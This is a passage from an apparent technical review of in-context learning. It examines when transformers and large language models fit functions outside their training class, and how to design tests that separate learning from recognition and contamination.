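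The researchers compared each transformer with ridge regression and with a list-based predictor, which averages the listed functions, weighting each by how well it fits the examples. Wurgaft and colleagues later used the same two predictors. With up to 64 functions on the list, the transformer behaved like the list-based predictor and did poorly on new functions. As the list grew, the transformer's error on new functions approached that of ridge regression. The list-based predictor needed a much longer list for its error to do the same.

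A further experiment located the change more precisely by training on more sequences without adding functions. The extra training made the transformer less like ridge regression when the list held 1,024 to 16,384 functions, and more like it when the list held 32,768 or more. The threshold therefore lies between 16,384 and 32,768 functions.

Training measures accuracy only on the listed functions, and the list-based predictor is the best possible for those. It is also the Bayesian answer if the prior covers only those functions. Past the threshold, the transformer had a higher training error than this predictor, but it could fit functions to which that prior gives no probability. Raventós and colleagues therefore called its behaviour non-Bayesian, though the label depends on the choice of prior, since ridge regression is the Bayesian answer under a Gaussian prior. The transformer behaved as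 if it had worked out the distribution from which the listed functions were drawn.

An approximate memory of the list doesn't explain the result. The researchers modeled such a memory by replacing each listed function with a small cloud of similar functions. Even with the cloud size that worked best on new functions, this method did worse than the transformer. The threshold also rose only about in proportion to the number of coefficients, to roughly 2¹⁵ functions for 16 coefficients and 2¹⁶ for 32, whereas the number needed to fill the space of possible functions grows exponentially. A smaller transformer had a lower threshold, between 2¹¹ and 2¹² functions.

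All of this involves the lowest level of novelty, because the listed functions and the test functions came from the same distribution.

### How little machinery this takes

Turnbull and Simon (2026), in *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning*, repeated the experiment with kernel regression in place of a transformer. Kernel regression treats a whole prompt as one input and predicts its answer from the answers to similar training prompts, using a similarity formula fixed in advance. It has no attention layers and learns no internal features, yet it can predict new linear functions.

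The reason lies in the order in which it learns. One can write the list-based predictor as a sum of polynomial terms in the numbers in the prompt, and kernel regression learns the simplest terms first. As the number of training prompts grows, it goes through three phases:

1. It uses the average of the listed functions, whatever the examples show.
2. It learns a third-degree term, the sum over examples of y_i (x_i · x_query). This is the same sum that von Oswald and colleagues derived from one step of gradient descent. With enough examples in the prompt it comes close to ridge regression, and the error on new functions reaches its minimum.
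3. It learns higher-degree terms, which depend on finer details of the list. These pull its predictions towards the listed functions, and the error on new functions rises again.

Turnbull and Simon conclude that a model which generalises in this setting is underfitting. It has learned the simple part of the list-based predictor but not yet the rest. Underfitting would explain how training can produce an ability that it doesn't reward. It also fits Wurgaft and colleagues' finding that long training can push a model back towards memorising. Raventós and colleagues had argued against underfitting because their small models showed the same threshold after four times as much training. However, the kernel theory predicts that memorising can take an extremely long time.

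In the kernel account, the arrangement of the training functions matters more than their number. For functions with three coefficients, Turnbull and Simon chose four training functions whose coefficients averaged zero and varied equally in every direction, like the corners of a regular tetrahedron. A network with fixed random features began to learn the third-degree term after about a million training prompts. Once it had learned the term, it fitted new functions almost perfectly, and it showed no sign of memorising the four training functions after a billion prompts.

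Those prompts had 96 examples each. The third-degree term recovers a fraction L/(L + d + 1) of the true coefficients, where L is the number of examples and d the number of coefficients. This fraction is 96% for those prompts but only 64% for 16 examples of a function with 8 coefficients, so a good transformer must use more than this term.

Turnbull and Simon also tested the idea on 12-layer transformers with 256 training functions, far below the threshold of Raventós and colleagues. Transformers trained on randomly drawn functions first generalised and then began to memorise. The researchers then adjusted the set of functions so that its fourth cumulant, a statistic related to how often extreme values occur, was zero, as it is for a Gaussian distribution. A transformer trained on the adjusted set kept generalising until the end of training.

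Success on new linear functions is weak evidence that a model contains a general learning algorithm, because a fixed cubic formula accounts for much of that success. The formula's prediction is always a linear function of the query, so it would fit a straight line to a parabola however many examples it was given.

### How much of the space training covers

*When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* draws its training functions from a cap on a sphere, so the researchers could widen the cap as well as add functions. Given 50 noiseless examples, transformers trained on narrow caps did well inside the cap and worse outside it. The paper reports a transition when the cap's edge was about 120° from its centre. Transformers trained on caps at least that wide did about equally well everywhere, even on functions 175° from the centre. With noise in the outputs, the transition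 came at about 135°.

In 10 dimensions, most of a sphere's surface lies near the equator, so a 120° cap covers about 94% of the surface and a 135° cap covers more than 99%. But the share covered can't determine where the transition occurs, because with three coefficients a 120° cap covers only 75% and the transition was still near 120°. The transition also stayed near 120° for transformers with 2, 3 and 10 layers.

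The functions in the uncovered part are still far from any training function. For a test function 55° past the edge of a 120° cap, the nearest training function gives an error of 0.85, where always answering zero gives an error of 1. A weighted average of training functions could reduce this to about 0.25. The paper's threshold for generalising is an error below 0.04, so a model that meets it can't be selecting or averaging functions from that cap.

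Transformers trained on caps as narrow as 45° also did better on functions at 175° than the best Bayesian predictor for their cap. But a model could do this by predicting zero every time, because the nearest function in a 45° cap has an error of about 3.3 at 175°.

The researchers then trained 480 transformers, varying both the width of the cap and the number of functions in it, from 4 to 2,048. Three regimes appeared:

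- With few functions, the model fitted the training functions and nothing else.
- With many functions from a narrow cap, it also fitted new functions from inside the cap.
- With many functions from a wide cap, it fitted functions from the whole sphere.

The boundary of the last regime ran diagonally across the diagram, so the required width of the cap depended on how many functions it contained.

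Similar transitions occurred in tasks other than linear regression. In a classification task, where the label depends on whether a linear score passes a threshold, the transition was near 135°. For ReLU networks with 12 parameters, it was near 60° when all the parameters came from one sphere and near 135° when each layer's parameters came from a separate sphere. The 60° result is hard to compare with the others because the main test stopped at 90° from the centre, to avoid the region where opposite networks resemble each other.

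These results reach the third rung of the ladder, where the test functions come from a region of the class that was left out of training. The test functions always had the same form as the training functions.

### Adding a few combinations to the training data

The fourth level consists of combinations of functions that appeared only separately in the training data. Zhang and colleagues found that their comparison model, which was trained on single waves, mostly failed on sums of two waves. Their other model was also trained on one kind of sum, sin x + sin 2x.

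Training on that one kind of sum improved predictions on most of the others. After 31 to 40 examples, the squared error on sin x + cos 2x was 0.0002, compared with 0.061 for the comparison model. On the sum of all four waves it was 0.0007, compared with 0.184, although every sum in training had only two terms. The error on cos x + sin 2x fell less, from 0.047 to 0.0053, and the error on sin x + cos x, which the comparison model already predicted well, did not improve.

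Products were harder to fit. On the product of all four waves, the comparison model did no better than random guessing, with an error of 0.051. Training on one kind of product reduced the error to 0.0099, and training on four kinds reduced it to 0.0070. The researchers report a larger benefit from adding kinds of product, but their average includes products that the later models had trained on. On sin x · cos 2x, which was in no model's training data, the error fell from 0.023 with no products in training to 0.0076 with one kind and 0.0022 with four.

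Zhang and colleagues looked for the same pattern in a practical task by fine-tuning LLaMA-2 to call software tools. One version trained only on requests that needed a single tool, and the other also trained on requests that needed several. With 16 multi-tool examples in the prompt, the single-tool version completed 26.3% of new multi-tool requests and the mixed version completed 32.0%. Most of that gap was already there without examples, when they completed 24.1% and 29.0%. The examples added 2.2 points for the single-tool version and 3.0 for the mixed one, so the mixed training mainly improved the model's ability to handle multi-tool requests and only slightly improved its learning from the prompt.

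### Training on the parts alone

A model can sometimes handle combinations of its training functions without having seen any combinations in training. Kwon, Xu and colleagues (2025) proved this for a simple case in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of In-Context Learning*. Suppose half of the training functions use only inputs 1 to 5, and the other half use only inputs 6 to 10. A test function that uses all ten inputs has probability zero in training, but it is a sum of two functions that could have occurred there. The set of all weighted sums of the training functions is called their span.

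In general, the theorem has two groups of linear functions, each with r free coefficients, and every function in one group is uncorrelated with every function in the other. The test functions are blends at any angle between the groups. If the outputs contain noise with variance σ², the expected squared error is below σ² + δ whenever each training prompt has more than this many examples, and the test prompt has at least as many:

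(2(r + σ²) + 1) × (r/δ − 1)

With r = 5 and no noise, under the formula, the error falls below 10% of the variance only with more than 99 examples, and below 1% only with more than 1,089. Least squares on 20 inputs needs only 20 noiseless examples to be exact. A second theorem extends the result to any number of groups.

The proof assumes independent standard Gaussian inputs and a single attention layer without the usual normalising step, whose weights are optimal for its training data. The layer averages y_i x_i over the examples, which approximates the function's true coefficients when the prompt is long, and multiplies the average by a learned matrix. In the limit of long prompts, this matrix keeps the part of the average within the span of the training functions and removes the rest, so the coefficients of a blend of those functions pass through unchanged.

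The layer succeeds here partly because it can represent so little. Its best weights depend only on the covariance of the training coefficients, which is the same, apart from a scale factor, whether each function uses five of the inputs or all ten. The layer therefore can't learn that its training functions came in two separate groups. Turnbull and Simon make the related point that models of this kind can't express the list-based predictor and so can't memorise.

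A standard transformer could learn the difference, so its results are more informative. Kwon and colleagues trained a six-layer transformer on the two groups, with 20 inputs in total. Once the prompt was long enough, its error fell almost to zero for blends at every angle. The training functions' tiny coefficients on the remaining inputs can't explain this result, because the same tiny coefficients didn't help a transformer trained on one group to fit the other.

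Kwon, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning*, worked out what happens outside the span. If the span has q dimensions and the test functions are tilted away from it by an angle θ, the error in long prompts approaches:

q sin² θ + σ²

The test functions have variance q, so without noise the error is a fraction sin² θ of the variance. This equals R, the fraction that the best function in the span leaves unexplained. The standard transformer's error settled at the same value. Kwon and colleagues suggest that models appear to succeed outside the training distribution because the test functions were already in the span.

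The experiments with caps show that being inside the span of the training functions isn't enough for a standard transformer to fit a function, though it may be necessary. Even a very narrow cap contains ten functions whose weighted sums include every linear function of ten inputs. If covering the span were sufficient, transformers trained on narrow caps should have fitted the whole sphere, but they didn't.

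### Two opposite results on sums of waves

For linear functions, the blends belong on the third rung, because they have the same form as the training functions. Kwon and colleagues also tested the fourth rung. They trained a transformer on random multiples of cos πx, cos 2πx and cos 3πx, one at a time, with inputs between 0 and 1, then tested it on weighted sums of the three. Its error was negligible for every mixture, even though the best single cosine leaves two thirds of the variance unexplained when all three contribute equally. A transformer trained on cos πx alone did worse the further a mixture was from cos πx. Experiments with three polynomials, of degrees 1 to 3, gave the same pattern.

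Zhang and colleagues found the opposite for their comparison model, and neither group explains the difference. Several differences between the experiments might account for it. Kwon's prompts held 150 examples, and Zhang's held about 40. Kwon's cosines were exactly uncorrelated over the inputs, while Zhang's waves were only approximately so. Zhang and colleagues also shifted their waves up or down and trained on five kinds instead of three.

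Kwon's transformer could have scored very well through some kind of local smoothing, without combining any cosines, because the prompts are long. With 150 inputs spread between 0 and 1, copying the output of the nearest example would leave only about 0.2% of the variance unexplained, even for the fastest of the three waves. Queries in a held-out band of inputs would test for smoothing. The linear experiments don't have this problem, because with 20 inputs the nearest example is usually far away.

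The disagreement between the two experiments is less surprising given what training rewards. As with Yadlowsky's blends of lines and cosines, no training prompt could have come from a mixture of waves, so a model that adds waves together and a model that picks one of them can have equally low training error. Which model emerges depends on details such as the network's design and the course of its training, and a small change to the set-up could reverse the outcome.

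### The shape of the training distribution

Training on more functions doesn't always help. In *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning*, Letey, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2025) derived the error of a simplified attention layer when the training and test coefficients vary by different amounts in different directions. The error depends on a measure of misalignment, which is large when the test functions vary most in directions where the training functions varied least. Adding training functions steadily reduces the error when the two distributions match, but can increase it when they are poorly aligned. For this layer, the best training distribution sometimes differs from the test distribution. The misalignment measure also predicted the errors of standard transformers.

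*How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?* (Azizian and Hasan, 2026) studies how common extreme parameter values should be in training. A parameter drawn from a standard Gaussian distribution has an absolute value above 5 about once in 1.7 million draws, compared with about once in 65 for Student's t-distribution with 3 degrees of freedom, which has heavier tails. The paper's theory predicts that heavy tails help a model identify an unusual function from its examples, but make it generalise worse when training data are scarce. Experiments on random processes supported both predictions. These findings bear on the second rung of the ladder, where functions are possible in training but extremely rare.

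### What a transformer can represent and what training produces

Petrov and colleagues (2024) proved that a transformer with fixed weights can approximate any continuous function given a suitable prompt, a property called universal approximation in context. Transformers can therefore, in principle, represent functions outside their training class, so a failure there may not mean that the network is unable to represent the right answer.

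The prompt in that proof is a sequence of vectors chosen to encode the desired function, so whoever chooses them must already know the function. The model's weights in the proof are also set by hand. The test with out-of-class functions is more demanding because the model has to work out the function from a limited number of input-output pairs.

The experiments on training data suggest that training is often the obstacle. Zhang and colleagues' two models had the same design, but only the one trained on one kind of sum succeeded on most other kinds. Similarly, transformers of the same design succeeded when trained on a wide cap but not on a narrow one. In these cases the network could represent a good solution, but training on the narrower data didn't lead to it.

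Limited capacity can also help a model generalise by making it harder to specialise. A single attention layer without the normalising step generalises across the span because it can't represent anything more specialised. Raventós and colleagues found that larger networks sometimes needed more training functions before they stopped behaving like the list-based predictor.

### Does diverse training only enlarge the class?

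A sceptic could say that in all these successes the model only recognises a function from a class it learned in training. On this view, a transformer trained on a wide cap has learned the class of all linear functions, and one trained on a few sums has learned the class of all weighted sums of its waves. Diverse training would then only give the model a larger class to select from.

Transformers can fit functions outside their pre-training class. A transformer pre-trained on functions from a 120° cap does well beyond the cap's edge, where a predictor limited to the cap's functions and their averages does badly. Similarly, the transformers of Raventós and colleagues fitted functions that were not on their pre-training list. If these models were choosing from a class, it was larger than the one in their training data.

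The objection is more plausible as a claim about the model's effective class, meaning the functions it can fit well after training, and there is some evidence for this version. A larger class should make fitting harder, because the model needs more information to find the right member. Transformers trained on narrow caps beat least squares inside the cap when the prompt was short, but those trained on wide caps lost this advantage. Zhang and colleagues' model trained on sums had almost twice the comparison model's error on single waves, though both errors were tiny.

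The successes also stop where this version predicts. For linear functions outside the span, the error was what would be expected from the best function inside it. The transformers failed in the experiment by Hill, Eyre and Creager, where the test coefficients were at right angles to those in training. The new sums and products all used waves from the training data. None of these experiments shows success on the fifth rung, where the function is built from components absent from the training data.

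But researchers have to specify the effective class before the test, or a sceptic could enlarge it after every success. The span of the training functions is a good candidate because they can calculate it in advance. They could take a model that fits all weighted sums of sin x, cos x, sin 2x and cos 2x, and gradually add sin 5x to the test functions. If the new wave is uncorrelated with the others and contributes 30% of the variance, R is 0.3. An error that levels off at 30% of the variance would support the sceptic. If the error fell well below that, including over ranges of inputs with no examples, the model would be fitting something that no weighted sum of its training waves could produce.

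## Setting up the test for a large language model

The function f(x) = 0.5x + 0.5 cos(2πx) is out of class for a small transformer trained only on separate lines and cosines. The web text used to train a large language model probably includes many functions of this kind, though perhaps not with these coefficients. Airline traffic, electricity use and carbon dioxide readings, for example, also combine a steady trend with a regular cycle.

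Nobody can write down the pre-training class of a large language model, because its training text is so varied and usually secret. A researcher therefore can't calculate R or the best in-class error, so the test can't rely on the plateau that recognition predicts. The researcher has to argue instead that the training text is unlikely to have supplied the function. The usual arguments for this work well for individual functions but much less well for kinds of function.

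### Drawing from a set too large to cover

A researcher can show by counting, without seeing the training data, that the data almost certainly doesn't include a randomly drawn Boolean function of 10 bits. Such a function gives a yes or no for each of 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible inputs, so there are 2¹⁰²⁴ of them, or about 1.8 × 10³⁰⁸. Even if the training corpus had 100 trillion tokens (the pieces of text a language model reads and writes), which is fewer than 2⁴⁷, and each token specified a different function, the chance that the corpus included the drawn function would be below 2⁻⁹⁷⁷.

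A function drawn this way is a random lookup table, so no method can predict its outputs at new inputs better than chance. After the model has seen the outputs for 1,000 of the 1,024 inputs, 2²⁴ functions (about 17 million) still fit, and half of them give "yes" at any remaining input. Similarly, *Interactive Program Induction with Language Model Priors* (2026) points out that infinitely many computer programs fit any finite set of examples but disagree on other inputs, so a learner needs some prior preference among them.

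The set therefore has to be smaller and more structured. Since k yes-or-no outputs can distinguish at most 2ᵏ functions, identifying an arbitrary member of a set of 2⁶⁰ functions takes at least 60 examples. A set of this size could work, because the imaginary corpus would cover at most one in 8,192 of its functions, and a prompt with a few hundred examples could contain enough information to identify one. But the set can also be too small. There are only 1,024 parity functions of 10 bits, and a corpus could easily contain them all.

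But the structure that makes the functions learnable may have appeared in the pre-training data. There are more linear functions of 20 inputs than any corpus could list, yet Garg and colleagues' transformer predicted new ones because they all had the same form. A large number of possible functions therefore rules out the model having memorized the individual function, but doesn't show that the form is new to it.

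### Recent, private and searchable data

A researcher can also use data created after the model's training cutoff. If the cutoff date is accurate and covers the later rounds of training too, the model can't have seen that data. But the function behind the data may still be familiar, since next year's temperatures will follow much the same seasonal curve as last year's.

Freshly generated tests have the same weakness if they change only the constants. *DiscoverPhysics* (2026), a benchmark in which language models work out the laws of simulated worlds, criticizes earlier physics tests for this, since they typically used standard laws with shifted parameters. Its own worlds have non-standard force laws. *MatheMagic* (2025) alters the rules of arithmetic and checks whether models fall back on the ordinary ones. With 64 examples, one model gave the ordinary answer to 14.5% of questions when the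 examples followed a consistent altered rule and to 44.5% when they were incoherent, so it was evidently responding to the rule. However, an altered sum may be only a familiar operation with an extra step.

Using private data also doesn't guarantee that the type of task is new to the model. Wang and colleagues discuss an experiment by Kossen and colleagues, in which language models learned from examples to identify who wrote private messages. The messages were not in the training corpus, but other authorship problems may well have been. Private data can also become unsuitable for further tests after one use if the company running the model trains its next model on users' prompts.

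When a model's training corpus is open, researchers can search it for the test material. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the training data of Olmo 3, an open language model, for "semantic duplicates", meaning training items that differ in wording from a test problem but teach what is needed to solve it. They covered all the post-training data and 1% of the pre-training data, retrieved the texts most similar to each problem, and had another language model judge the matches. Every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python tasks, had at least one duplicate, as did 76% of the problems from the programming competition site CodeForces. Developers' usual filters mostly look for matching strings of text, and no single filter removed more than 6.5% of the duplicates.

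Their training experiments are more relevant to kinds of function. They further trained Olmo 3 on duplicates of half the problems in a set of reasoning puzzles, and its accuracy rose by about 20 percentage points on both halves. When duplicates made up 4 in 10,000 items, a rate they estimated to be realistic, accuracy on the unseen half still rose by 10 to 11 points. Scores on related benchmarks mostly did not improve. So a model can do better on unseen problems because it has seen others of the same kind. Under the recognition account, the same is true of functions.

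Finding a match shows that the training text contained that kind of problem, but finding none is weaker evidence that it didn't. A random 1% sample of the corpus has a 1% chance of including a document that occurs once, and a 63% chance of including at least one copy of a document that occurs 100 times. Functions are also harder to search for than programming problems, because the same curve could appear as a formula, a table, a loop in a program or a description of a chart.

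### Functions that nearly equal familiar ones

An invented formula can look unusual and still be almost the same as a common one. *Learning vs Retrieval* (Nafar, Venable and Kordjamshidi, 2024) gives the example y = 10x + sin(5πx) + cos(6πx), which is close to y = 10x. If the inputs are spread evenly from 0 to 10, the sine and cosine terms account for only about 0.1% of the variance. Nafar and colleagues raise this objection to earlier work by Vacareanu and colleagues, who had used such formulas to avoid contamination.

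Nafar and colleagues also suspect that models can recognise a dataset from its numbers alone. They hid the column names in three real datasets and gave language models one, two or three columns. Extra columns improved predictions of insurance costs and used-car prices, but the gains did not match how informative each column was. They saw no such pattern in data on Indian students' chances of graduate admission, which they considered least likely to be in the training text. This evidence is suggestive at best, because the admissions columns were highly correlated and extra columns would have added little information anyway.

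Since the true pre-training class is unknown, a researcher can specify a list of functions to stand in for it before the test. The list might include polynomials up to degree 5, exponentials, logistic curves, sine waves and sums of any two of these. The researcher calculates R for each candidate function against this list, on the test inputs. For the trend-plus-cycle function, R is 0, which rules it out as a test function. The best fits from the list also serve as reference predictors.

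If the model succeeds and a sceptic responds by adding "all smooth curves" to the list, the disagreement becomes largely about the word "learning", because a model that can fit any smooth curve from examples does most of what people mean by it.

### New labels for familiar categories

Relabelling is a popular way to make a task look new. The researcher keeps the categories and changes only their names, so that positive film reviews get the label 7 and negative ones get 3. Pan and colleagues used this method to separate task recognition from task learning. They prepared 16 classification datasets in three versions:

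- The ordinary version had natural-language prompts and correct labels.
- The random version had the same prompts, but with labels drawn at random, so that only the inputs and the set of possible labels could identify the task. Accuracy here measures task recognition.
- The abstract version had no instructions, and numbers, letters or symbols replaced the labels. Accuracy here measures task learning.

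The researchers randomly reassigned the abstract labels for every prompt, because even "0" turned out to have a negative association. With 16 examples, the largest GPT-3 and OPT models did about as well with abstract labels as with the ordinary prompts.

This requires very little learning about the function itself. If a model already separates positive reviews from negative ones, there are only two ways to assign the labels 3 and 7, and a single example shows which is right. With ten categories, there are about 3.6 million ways to assign the labels, but one example of each category is still enough. The model doesn't have to find a new boundary between categories in either case. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that models may be mapping the examples back to concepts from pre-training, which could count as an advanced form of task recognition.

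Wang and colleagues' experiment with rounded linear scores reproduced this effect in small transformers. Each input x was a list of numbers, and the number of the correct label was:

label = (0.4 × w·x, rounded down) + s

Each prompt had its own coefficients w and shift s, which applied to all its examples. With 20 inputs, most scores take one of about eight whole-number values, so a prompt with 50 examples will nearly always contain the label the model needs to copy.

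The researchers trained three models, one on shifts from 100 to 200, one on 100 to 1,000 and one on 100 to 2,000. They tested all three on shifts from 3,000 to 3,100, which produced labels that none had seen. Only the model with the widest training range did well, and it lost that advantage when a quadratic function replaced w·x.

Wang and colleagues found something similar in Llama-3-8B. They gave it sentences that could be sorted by sentiment, type or location, with meaningless strings as labels. As the number of examples grew, the model increasingly followed whichever criterion had produced the labels. All three criteria were familiar, so the model only had to use the examples to select one. In another test, the correct answer was an ordinary label spelled backwards, such as "evitisop". The model more often reversed the query word, a task that is probably more common in its training text.

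Tong, Zeng and Zhang (2026), in *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach*, treat unfamiliar wording and unfamiliar tasks separately in a Bayesian theory. If the whole prompt uses the same strange notation, its misleading effect stays fixed while the evidence from the examples grows. Under the theory's assumptions, the error then shrinks exponentially with the number of examples. A recognition account can therefore easily explain success with consistent new labels. But in this theory, a model cannot perform a task with zero prior probability unless someone breaks it into familiar steps.

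### Writing numbers as text

The small transformers received each number as a quantity, whereas a language model receives digits. *Quantifying the added value of human forecaster discussions* (2026) notes that number tokens don't directly encode numerical distance. 9.99 and 10.00, for example, are nearly equal but share no digits. Printing every number with the same number of decimal places helps, as does repeating part of the test in a second format. *RELISH* (2026) points out that the same number can be written in several ways, such as 1.0 and 1.00. Researchers should therefore score the value rather than the string. They should also report the number of unreadable answers, because dropping these without saying so could make the model look more accurate than it is.

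Rounding can destroy the information in the examples. In *In-Context Function Learning in Large Language Models*, the outputs have a standard deviation of about 0.045. Rounding them to one decimal place would turn about three quarters of them into 0.0, while rounding to two would add only about 0.4% to their variance. The reference predictors should get the same rounded numbers as the model.

The choice of scale matters too, because language models' numerical predictions tend toward certain values and patterns by default. Lei and Cooper (2026), in *Elicitation Matters*, asked models to complete bell-shaped curves from two points and found that the predictions rarely went much above 1. Some models' answers followed a straight line or a steady trend even when the prompt contained no examples. A researcher can measure these defaults by running the queries without examples, then choose test functions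 that don't resemble them. The researcher can also flip or rescale the outputs and check whether the predictions change to match.

The order of the examples can change a language model's predictions, though it doesn't affect least squares or Gaussian-process regression. When Nafar and colleagues sorted the examples by output, accuracy fell, and it fell more steeply with 100 examples than with 10. Ascending order raised the average prediction and descending order lowered it, as if the models were continuing the sequence. Sorted, evenly spaced inputs carry a similar risk, because a model could extend the list of outputs without using the inputs. Random order avoids this, and repeating a prompt in several orders shows how much the answer depends on the order.

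### Names, descriptions and queries

Column names can let a model rely on what it remembers instead of fitting the data. Nafar and colleagues compared prompts that used real names, such as mileage and used-car price, with prompts that used only "Feature 1" and "Output". The real names helped a lot with 10 examples, but the difference had almost disappeared by 100. Replacing the real names with unrelated ones gave the same results as the anonymous version.

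They measured the benefit of real names as the percentage by which the names reduce the error. If a prediction of a car's price is off by $200 with anonymous names and by $150 with real ones, the benefit is 25%. A test of learning should use neutral names. It is also safer to rescale the values, because they can give hints too. For example, whole numbers from 18 to 64 beside a column of zeros and ones look like ages and a yes-or-no attribute.

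A description of the function has a similar effect. Lei and Cooper gave language models a few points and sometimes named the type of curve. The right name improved the fit, and a wrong one made it worse. If a prompt describes the test function as a line plus a cosine, the model only has to estimate the coefficients. The prompt in the main version of the test should therefore reveal as little as the one in *MIR-Bench* (2025), which mentions only "some function" and asks for its output at a new input. A second version can state the true form, which the informed fit among the reference predictors is also given. If the model still fails, not knowing the form can't be the only reason it failed the main version.

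Researchers who sweep the query should put each query in a separate prompt. Lei and Cooper found that when models answered a list of queries at once, later answers depended on earlier ones. The resulting curves were smoother but less faithful to the examples.

### Direct answers, written reasoning and code

A language model can answer the same query in three ways, and a score means little unless we know which one it used.

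In the direct condition, the model writes only the number. This is the closest condition to the experiments on small transformers, but a small transformer produces its prediction in one forward pass (one run of the network), while a language model needs a pass for every token. A four-token number therefore takes four passes. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) acknowledges this about its own limits on output length.

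Extra tokens can improve a model's accuracy even if they contain no reasoning. In *Reading Between the Dots* (2026), Kimi K2's accuracy on questions that required adding two recalled facts rose from 27.3% to 35.6% when 50 counting tokens separated the question from the answer. The direct condition should therefore exclude filler as well as reasoning. Some models let the user switch reasoning off, or accept a prompt that already contains an empty reasoning section. Others allow neither, so they can't be tested in the direct condition. De Wynter left reasoning models out of the study for this reason.

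In the written-reasoning condition, the model can write as much as it needs but has no tools. *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* (2026) uses a similar set-up to test whether models can predict what programs will do. When the task is to fit a function, the model can try several forms, calculate differences between outputs or work through least squares by hand. Success shows that the model can carry out a fitting procedure in text, but it may have learned that procedure from a textbook, and the network might be unable to fit the function directly.

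Reasoning before answering doesn't always improve a model's accuracy. *The Curse of CoT* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared direct answers with answers given after reasoning, using 16 models and nine sets of pattern-finding tasks. Direct answers were more accurate by 5.1 percentage points on average. Reasoning lowered accuracy partly because it put more text between the examples and the answer. The evidence for this is that accuracy also tended to fall when models had to recite Shakespeare's sonnets before answering. These models are now old, and most of the tasks involved symbols or words, so the result may not hold for current models fitting curves. It would still be useful to include a control condition in which the model writes filler text of the same length as the reasoning.

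The formula a model writes down may also differ from whatever produced its prediction. In *Beyond Prediction*, Liu, Wan and Liu (2026) checked that their examples were consistent with only one rule, so ambiguous data could not explain a wrong answer about the rule. The models often predicted new cases accurately but stated the wrong rule. A researcher should score the stated formula separately from the predictions, and check whether applying it gives the model's prediction.

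With code execution, a language model could use a regression library to fit a Gaussian process to the examples. The Gaussian process would fit almost any smooth function, whatever the language model's training contained. This shows that the language model can pick a suitable method, run it correctly and judge the result, but not that its forward pass fits the function. The natural baseline is the same library run automatically with standard settings, because only an improvement over that baseline is due to the language model's choices. Those choices can be poor even when the candidates are good. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) found that models proposed better laws than the ones they selected.

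| Condition | What success shows | What to report |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | The network can fit the function in the few passes it takes to write a number | Limit on output length, method of switching reasoning off, share of unreadable answers |
| Written reasoning | The model can work out a fit step by step | Reasoning setting, tokens used, accuracy of the stated formula, agreement between formula and answer |
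| Code execution | The model can choose and run a suitable method | Code and libraries, all candidate fits, how the model chose among them, score of the automatic baseline |

Two recent papers report comparisons of some of these conditions, but neither comparison covers all three on numerical functions. *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (2026) measured a Gemini model at different reasoning settings. The highest setting used 21 times as many tokens as the lowest and did worse on some tasks. The same paper notes that code makes the calculation exact, but the model still has to translate the problem into the right program. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) discusses an experiment by Li and colleagues on visual puzzles, in which one model wrote a program for each puzzle and another of the same design predicted the answer directly. The two models solved different puzzles. Programs were better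 for precise calculations and for combining several rules, while direct prediction was better for vaguer visual concepts. If this result carries over to numerical functions, a model might fit smooth curves directly but need code to combine rules precisely, and a single score that mixes the conditions could hide that difference.

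## What tests on large language models have found

Researchers have tested language models on printed numbers, logical rules and random word classifications, with scores ranging from nearly perfect to chance. Except for the tests of altered scientific laws at the end of this section, the experiments used models released in 2025 or earlier, many of them small. These older scores don't describe current models, but the reasons the scores vary would apply to any model.

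### Printed numbers

Vacareanu, Negru and colleagues (2024), in *From Words to Numbers*, tested twelve language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. Each prompt listed examples under neutral names such as "Feature 1" and "Output" and told the model to write only the number. The researchers compared the models' answers with simple guesses, such as the average output, and with the predictions of standard regression programs fitted to the same examples at default settings.

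The clearest result was for linear functions with three inputs, only one of which affected the output. After 50 examples, Claude 3 Opus had a mean absolute error of 0.14 and GPT-4 had 2.26. Ordinary linear regression had 0.12, and two tree-based methods, gradient boosting and random forests, had 2.58 and 5.32. The researchers had rounded the inputs to two decimal places. With coefficients averaging 50, rounding the input for the predicted output would alone cause an error of about 0.12, so Claude 3 Opus was close to the best possible score. But every large model has seen linear functions in training, so a model that could only recognize familiar types of function would be expected to do just as well.

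The nonlinear functions included three that statisticians have used as benchmarks since the 1990s. One of them, Friedman #2, looks complicated:

y = √(x₁² + (x₂x₃ − 1/(x₂x₄))²)

Over the input ranges in the test, however, x₁ is usually much smaller than x₂x₃, and the fraction is tiny, so the product x₂x₃ alone explains about 99.8% of the variance. Claude 3 Opus beat every other method on this function except a linear regression with added polynomial terms, which can include that product directly.

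Because models could have met the Friedman functions in training, Vacareanu and colleagues also invented five new ones. The first was a line with two waves added, for x between 0 and 100:

y = x + 10 sin(5πx/100) + 10 cos(6πx/100)

Eight of the ten best methods on this function were language models, with Claude 3 Opus in first place. The waves are larger than in the version that Nafar and colleagues criticised, but the best straight line still explains about 95% of the variance. The function is also smooth, so with 50 examples, joining neighbouring points with straight lines would give an average error of about half a unit on outputs that span about 100 units. None of the regression programs in the comparison works this way. The tree-based programs predict in steps and plain linear regression misses the waves, so a language model could beat them just by interpolating well.

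The language models did much worse on functions generated by random neural networks, though they usually beat the simple guesses. These functions have no short formula for a model to recognise, so the result fits the recognition account. But the functions may also be harder to fit from a few examples.

### Functions without a formula

*In-Context Function Learning in Large Language Models* used functions drawn from a smooth and a rough Gaussian-process kernel, each at a short and a long length scale. The length scale sets how far apart two input points can be before their outputs become unrelated. Each of these four settings had 200 functions for each number of inputs from one to four. The main tests used Qwen-3 models with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters, which saw up to 49 examples and answered with a number only.

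As the number of examples grew, the models' errors approached those of Gaussian-process regression with the correct kernel and were well below the expected nearest-neighbour error. The two larger models did better than the smallest but did not differ significantly from each other.

The outputs in this test are so noisy that even a perfect predictor's error would be only about 30% lower than that of always answering zero. Some of the early improvement probably came from learning the scale of the outputs, because nothing before the first example shows that nearly all of them lie between −0.15 and 0.15. One small Llama model never learned the scale, and its errors stayed above 1. Shuffling the outputs among the examples would show how much of the improvement came from scale alone.

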